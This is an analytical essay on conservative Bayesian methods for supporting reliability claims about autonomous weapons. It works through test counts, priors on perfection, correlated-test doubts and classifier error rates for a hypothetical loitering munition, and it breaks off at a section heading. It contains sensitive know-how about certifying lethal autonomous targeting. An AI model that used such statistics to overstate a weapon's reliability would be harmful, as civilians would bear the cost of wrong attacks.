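# Prior evidence for conservative Bayesian reliability claims about autonomous weapons

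## Why failure-free testing needs prior evidence

Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on target judgment.

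Anyone fielding an autonomous weapon needs grounds for believing that it will almost never attack the wrong thing. Testing alone often cannot provide them, because showing that a failure rate is very low takes too many tests. Reliability researchers have therefore looked for ways to include what an assessor had good reason to believe before testing. One such method is conservative Bayesian inference, which has been used to assess nuclear protection systems and interprets those prior beliefs as pessimistically as possible. It can considerably reduce the number of tests needed, provided the beliefs are justified.

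### What the function does

The lethal autonomous function is the part of the weapon that selects and engages a target without a human decision on that target. First, detection software searches camera or infrared images for possible objects of interest. Classification then labels each object (tank, lorry, tractor), usually with a score for how well the label fits. Selection compares the label, score and position with the commander's limits, such as the permitted target types, area and time window. Engagement steers the weapon into the target and sets off the warhead. The function can abort up to the last moment, for instance if it has lost track of the object or the weapon is about to leave its permitted area. The US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time,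 area and other limits to terminate it or refer back to the operator.

For detection and classification, developers usually train a neural network on labelled examples, because nobody can write rules that distinguish a tank from a tractor in every light and from every angle. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short advocacy paper, say that regulators should concern themselves with the classification algorithm itself. The selection rules, the guidance and most of the abort logic are usually conventional code, which engineers write from a specification and can review line by line. However, this code can still depend on the neural network. A rule such as "abort if a civilian vehicle is close by" is one line of ordinary code, but its result depends entirely on the classifier's output.

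### A hypothetical munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. In this hypothetical example, a commander sends one to search a set area for armoured vehicles. Each encounter with an object it might attack, such as a tank, a school bus or a burnt-out hull, is one demand, meaning an occasion on which the function must decide correctly. A failure is an attack on something that is not a valid target.

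The munition might also fail by flying past a real tank, which could be fatal for the troops counting on it. That failure needs a separate requirement and a separate test, and the example leaves it out. However, a munition that never attacked anything would pass every test for wrong attacks, so a claim about wrong attacks is useful only for a weapon that someone has separately shown to find its targets.

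The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand from its operational profile. The operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use. The same software will have a different pfd over open steppe, where nearly every tracked vehicle is a tank, than at the edge of a farming village.

Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. Its errors still arrive at random because, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but it receives inputs in an unpredictable order. A program with no faults has a pfd of exactly zero and never fails in the stated use, however long it runs. This property is called perfection, or fault-freeness. The idea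 is at least coherent for a short piece of conventional code, but it is much more doubtful for a classifier, which always has some error rate.

The example sets the required bound, p, at 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters. No official document gives that number. The directive's policy section calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated, without a figure, and has the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Even that wording may change, because in June 2026 the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense how he would contain the risks if a revision compressed testing.

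A bound of 1 in 10,000 is moderate compared with what one would want, but ambitious compared with what anyone has been willing to certify. If an army launches 500 munitions and each meets 20 objects, a function that only just meets the bound will make an average of one wrong attack in those 10,000 encounters, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed an assessor to assume a probability of failure on demand better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. They also remark that military systems often have laxer safety requirements than similar civil ones, because safety against the system's own faults competes with safety against the enemy.

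### Thirty thousand clean encounters

Suppose the true pfd is exactly p. The chance of getting through one encounter without a failure is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a function this bad would survive the whole test at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and hence n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so n is about 3/p. A function with a failure probability above p would be even less likely to get through that many encounters without failing. For the munition, the exact answer is 29,956 encounters, or about 30,000.

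| Required bound on the pfd | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra encounters, but a bound ten times stricter takes ten times as many. A test range that managed 20 realistic encounters a day would need about four years for the munition, without a single wrong attack. Under the Pentagon's new acquisition model, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which autonomous systems the department scales up, according to a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A competition with 300 failure-free encounters would support a bound of only 1 in 100.

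A test plan that allows one wrong attack needs about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000. In practice, the developers will want to repair the fault behind a wrong attack, and the repaired function is no longer the one they tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can add a new fault of any size, and that the only evident way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. On that view, the count of failure-free encounters restarts at zero after a repair.

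*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical 95% confidence means that if the pfd were above the bound, a failure-free test this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this munition has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. To get that probability, an assessor has to treat the pfd itself as uncertain and assign probabilities to its possible values. The probabilities the assessor holds before seeing the test results are the prior. Bayes' theorem combines them with the results to give the posterior, the probabilities the assessor should hold afterwards.

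### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if the encounters are independent and the pfd stays the same. Thirty tanks in one column, in the same weather, are closer to one encounter than to thirty. Zhao and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about each mile a self-driving car travels. They concede that it may not hold but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

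The test encounters must also occur with the frequencies of the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testing a program in one environment could not establish its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. In war, the opponent has every reason to change the profile, and thirty thousand encounters with last year's vehicles are evidence only about last year's profile. The directive therefore calls for weapons that function against adaptive adversaries. Its 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors. Colijn and Podar add a slower kind of change, such as new uniforms missing from the data a classifier was trained on earlier in the war.

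Someone also has to notice every failure. This is easy enough on a test range, since the testers put the objects there. After a strike in a real war, the wreckage may not show what the munition hit. One unrecorded wrong attack among 30,000 encounters would weaken the bound they support from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 6,300.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing the most demanding systems this way would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a flight-control computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take 114 years. One failure is too few for a sound statistical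 test, and waiting for three would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

Developers who repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement also face impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on experimental data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure by a factor of less than four. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and those that remain cause failures rarely and so take longer to find.

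Engineers build very reliable hardware from mediocre parts by running several in parallel. Running several independently written programs and taking a vote can achieve the same for software if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would require testing the voted system for as long as a single program, so voting does not reduce the testing needed.

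In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian model, an observer with no prior belief watches a system run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, after the munition has completed 30,000 encounters without failure, which takes four years of testing on the range, the odds that it will complete another 30,000 without failure are about even.

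Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much prior belief an observer would need for a thousand hours without failure to support a median time to failure of a million hours. In one of the priors that just suffice, the observer already gives the system a probability of 0.458 of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 0.5. In another, the starting probability is 0.499, and the test adds almost nothing. An observer who believes in a million-hour system after a short test must therefore have very nearly believed in it beforehand. Such systems may well exist, and Littlewood and Strigini cite the American telephone switches of the time as complex software with an excellent record, but they argue that nobody could have known the software was so reliable before that record existed.

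This applies only partly to the munition. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. A munition with ten encounters an hour and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 fails about once in a thousand flying hours, which is only just in the range they call moderate. They also allow that testing can be feasible for a system with few demands if testers can run those demands much faster than they occur in use. A simulator that stages thousands of encounters overnight seems to meet that condition, but it works only as far as the simulated encounters resemble real ones, which is a large assumption for a camera looking at mud, smoke and camouflage. Running 30,000 encounters is therefore conceivable, but it takes a lot of work, which must be repeated after every substantial change to the software or the theatre and grows tenfold if the bound is tightened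 to 1 in 100,000.

A strong prior shortens the test. If the assessor can already justify a high probability that the function never fails, or fails far more rarely than the bound permits, the failure-free encounters need only remove the remaining doubt. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that such a strong prior must have a scientific foundation. After reviewing the kinds of evidence then available for conventional software, they expected that combining them would only slightly raise the reliability levels one could certify. Nearly thirty years later, Zhao and colleagues still considered how to combine such evidence with operational tests to support high reliability claims an open question, though they were more hopeful about what a limited prior can do. For an autonomous weapon, the possible sources of prior evidence are the service record of older weapons that did a similar job, the quality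 of the development process, mathematical proofs about parts of the software, and the results of earlier versions of the same model. The question is which of these, if any, could justify saying before the first test encounter that the munition will probably never attack the wrong thing.

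## How conservative Bayesian inference uses a partial prior

To apply Bayes' theorem in the standard way, an assessor needs a complete prior distribution for the munition's pfd, which gives a probability to every range of values between 0 and 1, such as the range from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 30,000. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can specify such a distribution accurately. People judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon learn how each turned out, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software has seen comparatively few products, and seldom learns the true pfd of the good ones because they hardly ever fail.

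### The belief hidden in a convenient curve

Analysts often avoid this problem by choosing a prior curve that is easy to calculate with, usually from the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. To get the posterior after n failure-free encounters, the analyst adds n to the second number.

The drawback of this convenience is that an assessor who had evidence only about the average pfd would have no grounds for choosing between priors that share that average. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three Beta priors that all have an average pfd of 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, the probability that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 10,000 is 0.60 under one prior, 0.63 under another and 0.83 under the third.

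The prior with parameters 1 and 10,000 (the one that gives 0.63) is the easiest to interpret. It is exactly what an assessor would hold after starting from a flat curve, with every pfd equally likely, and then observing 9,999 encounters without a failure. An assessor who adopts it for the munition is crediting the weapon with about 10,000 failure-free encounters that nobody ran, and so needs about 20,000 real ones for 95% confidence instead of 30,000.

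With plenty of data, the choice of prior would hardly matter because the data would outweigh it. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, a test of a very reliable system may produce no failures, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior the analyst chose.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as "I am 80% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit a statement like that. In principle, the method updates every one of them with the test results, and the assessor may claim only the lowest confidence that any of them gives. In practice, a theorem identifies the distribution that gives the lowest confidence, so no search is needed.

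The worst curve usually puts all the probability on two or three values of the pfd. Which curve is worst depends on the stated beliefs, the test results and the claim the assessor wants to make. For the munition, the two most important claims are that it will complete a campaign without a wrong attack and that its pfd is no higher than the required bound.

### A belief in perfection

Suppose the assessor can justify only a probability P that the function is perfect. With probability 1 − P the function has faults, and its pfd could be anything above zero.

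Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability on a single value, q. If any spread of possible values is replaced with the one value that would have made the observed clean run equally likely, a longer clean run becomes less likely. This is because a spread always includes some better-than-average functions, which are the ones likely to survive a long run, and a single value leaves them out.

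With that prior, the chance of getting through m more encounters after n clean ones is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor now has to find the q that makes R smallest, which lies somewhere between the extremes of almost zero and 1. If q were 1, a faulty function would have failed on its first encounter, so a single clean encounter would prove that the function had no faults. If q were almost zero, any faults would be harmless.

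When the future run is as long as the past one, so that m equals n, the answer has a simple form. Write s for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty function would have survived the test. Then R = [P + (1 − P)s²] / [P + (1 − P)s], which is smallest when s = √P/(1 + √P). At that point

R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

For P = 0.5 this is about 0.83, and for P = 0.9 it is about 0.97. These values are consistent with the "above 80%" and "more than 95%" that Strigini and Povyakalo read off their curves. The table applies the calculation to the munition after 30,000 clean encounters. Its last column covers the 500-munition campaign described earlier.

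| Prior probability of perfection | Least chance of another 30,000 clean encounters | Least chance of a clean campaign of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 73.0% |
| 0 | no useful bound | no useful bound |

Even odds on perfection therefore considerably raise the confidence we can have in a clean campaign. A function that only just met the required bound would have a 37% chance of one. But as the future run grows much longer than the test, R falls back towards P, because only a perfect function is certain never to fail.

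The last row differs sharply from Littlewood and Strigini's result, in which an observer with "no prior belief" could expect even odds of repeating the clean run. That observer had in fact assumed a particular prior distribution. An assessor who rules nothing out must allow for a prior that puts all its probability on one bad pfd. Under that prior, the clean test was luck and has no bearing on future performance.

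A prior that looks pessimistic can also lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose the assessor gives perfection a probability of 0.5 and, to be cautious, spreads the other half evenly over all pfds from 0 to 1. If the munition has faults, this assessor expects it to fail half the time. A munition that bad would probably fail within the first few encounters, so each clean encounter counts as strong evidence of perfection. After only 100 clean encounters, the probability of perfection rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and the predicted chance of another 100 is 99.5%, compared with 83% in the worst case.

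The most damaging alternative to perfection is a fairly good function. With P = 0.5 and 30,000 failure-free encounters, the worst q is about 1 in 34,000. A munition with that pfd had a 41% chance of passing the test and has the same chance of passing it again.

### A belief in an engineering goal

Zhao and colleagues start from a weaker belief than that the system is perfect. The claim to be supported is that the pfd is no worse than a required bound p. The developers aimed for a stricter engineering goal, ε, and the assessor has prior confidence θ that they achieved it. In their example of a self-driving car, θ might come from simulation, verification of a simple safety subsystem, or the record of similar systems.

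The worst prior again has two points. It puts probability θ on ε itself, because a function that only just meets the goal is less likely to produce a clean test than a better one. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a function that narrowly misses the bound is more likely to produce a clean test than a worse one.

It is easiest to follow the update in odds. Before testing, the odds that the function is good are θ to 1 − θ. Each clean encounter multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), since a good function passes an encounter slightly more often than a bad one. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must be long enough that

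[θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ ≥ 19.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ε and p are both tiny, gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The formula reproduces the figures published by Zhao and colleagues, who set p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the 2013 rate for American human drivers, and ε at one hundredth of that. It requires 69 million miles without a fatality when θ = 0.9 and 476 million when θ = 0.1. The classical calculation requires 275 million.

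For the munition, p is 1 in 10,000. The table shows the clean encounters needed for 95% confidence under two different goals.

| Prior confidence θ | Factor by which tests must raise the odds | Encounters if ε is 1 in 1,000,000 | Encounters if ε is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 7,550 | 14,900 |
| 0.8 | 4.75 | 15,700 | 31,200 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 29,700 | 58,900 |
| 0.1 | 171 | 51,900 | 102,800 |

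The classical test requires 29,956 encounters, which takes about four years at 20 a day. A prior confidence of 0.9 cuts that to about one year. A prior confidence of 0.5 barely shortens the test, and an assessor whose prior confidence is 0.1 has to test for much longer than one who uses no prior.

The reduction in testing at the top of the table comes almost entirely from the prior. At θ = 0.9 the odds are already 9 to 1, and a year of testing slightly more than doubles them. At θ = 0.95 the assessor already has the required confidence before the first encounter. If the evidence justified a θ of only 0.8, the same 7,550 encounters would give 89% confidence, and if it justified only 0.5, they would give 68%. A short test cannot correct an inflated θ because a bad function will often pass it too. A function with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 gets through 7,550 encounters without a failure 47% of the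 time.

The required number of test encounters also depends on the developers' goal. If they aimed at 1 in 20,000, only twice as strict as the bound, the number roughly doubles, because the tests have to distinguish two functions that behave much more alike. Replacing a goal of 1 in 1,000,000 with perfection reduces the number by only about 1%, so quasi-perfection is practically as good for this kind of claim. No amount of failure-free testing will support a bound stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about pfds below it.

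Each worst-case prior is valid only for the claim it was derived for. The worst-case prior for surviving a future run puts half its probability on perfection and half on a pfd of 1 in 34,000. Because it puts no probability above the bound of 1 in 10,000, using it to calculate confidence in that bound would give 100% before any testing. Zhao and colleagues show the same error with confidence in a bound and the average pfd, where using the wrong worst-case prior also gives an answer that is too optimistic.

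### Doubts about independence

All these results treat the encounters as independent. An assessor may think independence is probable but not certain, and Salako and Zhao extended the method to include that doubt. Their model adds one quantity, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the pfd, the encounters are independent. If it is higher, the outcomes are positively correlated, and both failures and successes tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, the first outcome repeats forever. A munition with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a clean test provides practically no evidence about it.

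Let d be the prior probability that the encounters are positively correlated. The worst prior attaches this doubt to a function that narrowly misses the bound, and makes the correlation perfect. As long as d is no larger than 1 − θ, the conservative confidence after n clean encounters is, very nearly,

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − p)ⁿ + d(1 − p)].

Testing shrinks the second term of the denominator, which stands for bad functions with independent failures. It never touches the third.

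A small doubt has little effect at first. For the munition with θ = 0.9, a goal of 1 in 1,000,000 and d = 0.01, the number of encounters needed for 95% confidence rises from 7,550 to about 8,900. Confidence peaks at 98.8% after around 68,000 encounters, then falls to 97% after a million without a failure and 38% after five million. By then even a function that met its goal would probably have failed at least once, so it is more likely that the test could not reveal failures than that the munition is good.

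Salako and Zhao found this rise and fall in their first paper with all three Beta priors, using a 5% doubt. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they show that it also happens when the assessor has only a partial prior, unless perfection is possible. If the goal is a pfd of exactly zero, confidence never falls but levels off at θ/[θ + (1 − p)d], because no test can distinguish a perfect function from a perfectly correlated one.

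Because of that ceiling, θ must be at least about 19 times d for an assessor to reach 95%, even if the function may be perfect. With a doubt of 5%, θ would have to be 0.95, so the assessor would already have the required confidence and would not need the test. An assessor with the same doubt but a lower θ can never reach 95% by clean testing alone. When d is as large as 1 − θ, clean encounters add nothing, so a prior confidence of 0.9 with a 10% doubt stays at 90% after any number of them.

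Slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken stricter claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, if independence is certain, 100,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 4.7 in 100,000 on the probability of failure, with 99% confidence. A 0.35% doubt about independence weakens the bound to 1 in 10. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes no noticeable difference when no test fails.

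A few failures can even help in the long run. A failure followed by a success shows that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated, so confidence can approach certainty after enough further clean encounters, though this requires a much longer test. However, if the failures are isolated and d is at least as large as θ, the conservative confidence stays at zero.

The model deliberately makes two simple assumptions, that each outcome depends only on the one before and that the kind of correlation stays the same throughout, so it cannot represent a software update or weather that changes over a season. But the causes that Salako and Zhao list are realistic for a weapon: the test encounters may be too easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce the difficult ones, or the people scoring the test may miss failures. An army that stages every encounter on one range with the same twelve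 target vehicles has good reason to set d well above 1%. Using different terrain and vehicles and having the scoring checked independently might remove the doubt, but more flights over the same range will not.

### What one failure does to the claim

If the assessor's only prior belief is a probability that the function is perfect, a single wrong attack leaves the reliability claim without support. The probability of perfection drops to zero, and because the assessor said nothing about how unreliable an imperfect function might be, the worst case is that it is very unreliable. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit, since the normal reaction when a product with a reputation for being free of design faults suffers what may be a design failure is to take it out of service and investigate.

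An assessor whose prior is a belief in an engineering goal can still recover from a failure, but only with much more testing. Zhao and colleagues also ask the assessor for a lower limit, the best failure rate that current technology could achieve. A failure is strong evidence against a function as good as that limit, so the worst prior moves the probability θ to the limit. In their example with one fatality and θ = 0.9, supporting a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, against 243 million by the classical method. If the assessor of the munition held that no such function could be better than 1 in a billion, a test with one wrong attack would need about 122,600 encounters instead of 7,550. The figure also assumes that the developers do not change the software.

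Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for claims about future failure-free operation. The assessor may divide the range of possible pfds into any number of intervals and state a probability for each, and so can add beliefs one at a time as evidence for them turns up. The test may contain failures. The worst prior places each interval's probability on a single point. If the test had no failures, this point is at an end of the interval for all but one interval, where it is found by solving an equation. As the intervals become finer, the answer approaches the one a complete prior would give.

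Salako and Muhammad use the solution to measure how much the assumed shape of a prior reduces the testing required. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of completing the next 46 without failure. When they keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to a pfd below 1 in 1,000,000, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the requirement rises to 46,861. The shape of the prior between those points, which nobody had justified, had replaced nine tenths of the longer test.

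### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Under the worst-case prior, the munition's pfd is either exactly 1 in 1,000,000 or just over 1 in 10,000, with nothing in between. No sensible engineer believes this, so it seems odd to base a decision on it, and the result may be too pessimistic to be useful.

Researchers who developed the method have made the second complaint themselves. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) asked how far clean tests can raise the probability of perfection. Their assessor states a prior probability of perfection and one further point on the curve. They found the worst case conservative, "so much so as to be of little practical interest". Suppose the assessor gives 50% to perfection, 40% to a pfd between zero and 1 in 1,000, and 10% to anything worse. The worst prior puts the 40%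 so close to zero that no feasible test could tell it from perfection. Clean testing, however long, can then remove only the last 10%, so the probability of perfection never rises above 56%.

Their remedy is to show the assessor what kinds of prior the stated beliefs still allow and ask whether any are unbelievable. The assessor might, for example, reject a prior with 40% of its probability in a very narrow range next to zero. This has to happen before the test, because an assessor who discards priors after they lead to a disappointing result is changing the beliefs to get a better one.

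Salako and Muhammad answer the first complaint by saying that the worst-case prior is only the least favourable way of filling in what the assessor's stated probabilities leave open, and was never meant to describe what the assessor believes. They consider a case in which the guaranteed chance of future success is zero even though the software has handled most of its past demands. They argue that calling this result "too" conservative is misguided, because it can be no more pessimistic than the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. If the result looks absurd, the assessor presumably knows something not yet included in the stated beliefs, and should state it and give the evidence.

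This reply seems right for a decision about whether to field a weapon. But as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge, the method's prediction can be safely pessimistic and still be useless. They recommend using a specific curve if there are strong reasons for it, and comparing its result with the worst case to see how much depends on the curve. The comparison also guards against rejecting priors too freely, since each prior that the assessor rejects without evidence reintroduces some of the unsupported belief that made the Beta curve unsuitable.

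The worst case is a poor guide for choosing between two weapons, since one may have a lower guaranteed reliability only because the assessor could say less about it.

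## What learned perception does to a claim of perfection

The calculations so far took the prior as given. For some software, a prior belief in perfection is reasonable. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, gives the example of a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Such a program may need only a few lines of code with hardly any branches, so developers who check it thoroughly have a good chance of getting it entirely right.

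Zhao argues that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Someone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion seems to admit that the software is too complex to be free of faults, and must then defend a number that is hard to believe. A claim of perfection can instead rest on the simplicity of the design. Zhao also cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who sees the usual assurance procedures for aircraft software as producing evidence of possible perfection rather than of a very low failure rate.

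The munition's rule against leaving its permitted area is similar to Zhao's example, but its classifier is not. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between hand-written decision rules and machine learning as a compromise, because hand-written rules are often easier to understand and verify, while machine learning typically scales better.

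### The error floor

The specification of the threshold program refers only to its input, so every reading has a correct answer. For the munition, the correct answer depends on what is on the ground, which the image may not contain enough information to determine. From far away, a tank and a tractor under a tarpaulin can produce practically the same few pixels. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same image will be wrong about one of them, so no amount of training can bring its error rate to zero.

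Image recognition networks make errors even in easy conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles on a single grass field. The radar's downward angle was 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. The network labelled 99.1% of 3,203 test images correctly and got about 29 wrong. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of CLIP, a network trained on internet images and their captions. The best version identified 88.5% of clear photographs of 18 vehicle types.

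An error rate of 0.9% is 90 times the munition's required bound, but it is not a pfd. These tests count mistaking a T-62 tank for a T-72 as an error, although the munition may attack either. The munition can hold fire when the classifier's score is low, which prevents some wrong attacks but can also make it miss valid targets. A strict threshold might therefore bring wrong attacks far below 0.9%. It eliminates them only if every object that is not a valid target scores below the threshold, and some real tanks must still score above it for the munition to attack anything.

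If the munition would have attacked even one tractor in the tests, its developers can no longer claim that it is perfect. They can retrain the classifier on that tractor, but this produces a new classifier, which may make new errors. They can also exclude such tractors from the stated use, but then the munition has to recognise them to avoid them.

If a classifier makes no errors in a test, the probability that it is perfect need not be zero, but the assessor would need a reason to think it is perfect when others of its kind make errors on test data. An error-free test of ordinary length is a weak reason.

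### Quasi-perfection as a substitute

Zhao calls a system quasi-perfect if its pfd is below a small number, ε, chosen so that the system or the whole fleet will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years needs an ε of about 1 in 10,000 for a 99% chance of no failure. For the same chance, the munition's campaign of 10,000 encounters needs an ε of about 1 in 1,000,000, which is the stricter of the two engineering goals used earlier.

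In the previous section's example, with 50% on perfection and 40% on a pfd between zero and 1 in 1,000, clean testing could never raise confidence in perfection above 56%. Zhao introduced quasi-perfection, which counts nearly perfect functions as successes, to remove that limit, but it helps little in practice. If ε is 1 in 1,000,000, the worst prior has the 40% just above ε, and 30,000 clean encounters still give only 56% confidence in quasi-perfection. A million would give 77%, and three million 96%.

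Although quasi-perfection works almost as well as perfection in the formulas, it is much harder to justify for a classifier. Evidence for perfection can come from reading the code and proving properties of it, without measuring a failure rate. Once the assessor accepts that the classifier makes errors, the claim becomes one about a failure rate, namely that these errors lead to a wrong attack less than once in a million encounters.

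Quasi-perfection also depends on the operational profile. A function that handles every input in its stated use correctly has a pfd of zero however often each input occurs, but a quasi-perfect function may fail on some inputs, and its pfd stays low only while those inputs are rare. Suppose the munition wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian lorries it meets under camouflage netting, and such lorries make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. These errors add 1 in 1,000,000 to the pfd. If such lorries make up half of all encounters, the pfd rises to 1 in 200, fifty times the required bound.

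### Ten thousand images without an error

Suppose a developer reports no errors on 10,000 independent images. The classical calculation then bounds the error rate at about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Even if each image counts as one encounter, that is three times the required bound and 300 times ε. Reaching ε would take about three million images without an error. The calculated bound also holds only if images occur in use with the same frequencies as in the test.

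An assessor with a prior confidence of 0.5 in the goal of 1 in 1,000,000 could use the 10,000 images to reach 73% confidence in the required bound of 1 in 10,000. Confidence in the goal would stay close to 50%, because a function that meets the goal and one that narrowly misses it would perform almost identically on the test. The assessor cannot also base the 0.5 on the images, because that would count the same evidence twice.

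Independence is also hard to achieve. Shaya warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. If the 10,000 images were really 500 encounters with 20 near-identical views each, the bound would weaken to about 6 in 1,000. In Salako and Zhao's model, failure-free results can reduce confidence when tests may be correlated, and they advise assessors to have enough evidence about reliability before testing begins.

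### No complete specification of the target

The lack of written rules for recognising a valid target also hinders formal proof. The network learns from labelled examples instead, so it may use anything that distinguishes the labels.

Shaya measured how well a network could identify a vehicle from the background alone. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining border. The network identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, accuracy was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Near-duplicate images shared between the training and test sets may explain part of the ATRNet-STAR result, since the official split divides the images at random.

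These networks were never shown the vehicles, so the experiment shows that the background can reveal the label, but not how far an ordinary network relies on it. Networks given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5% and 87.3% accuracy. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 4 to 6 points higher than the first network on the background alone, but almost the same on full images. Accuracy on full images, the usual measure, therefore does not show which cues a network has learned.

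Training examples can also leave gaps. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and ten others from only one. When he tested it on those ten from the missing angle, 45 degrees away, its accuracy was 9.0%. It mislabeled 89.5% of the images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. Shaya describes such errors as confident identifications, but he counted labels and did not report confidence scores, so it is unclear how many would have passed a strict threshold for attack.

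The definition of a valid target can also change while the images stay the same. Colijn and Podar mention changing legal definitions as one reason a combatant classifier may become less accurate over time.

### Errors that cluster by condition

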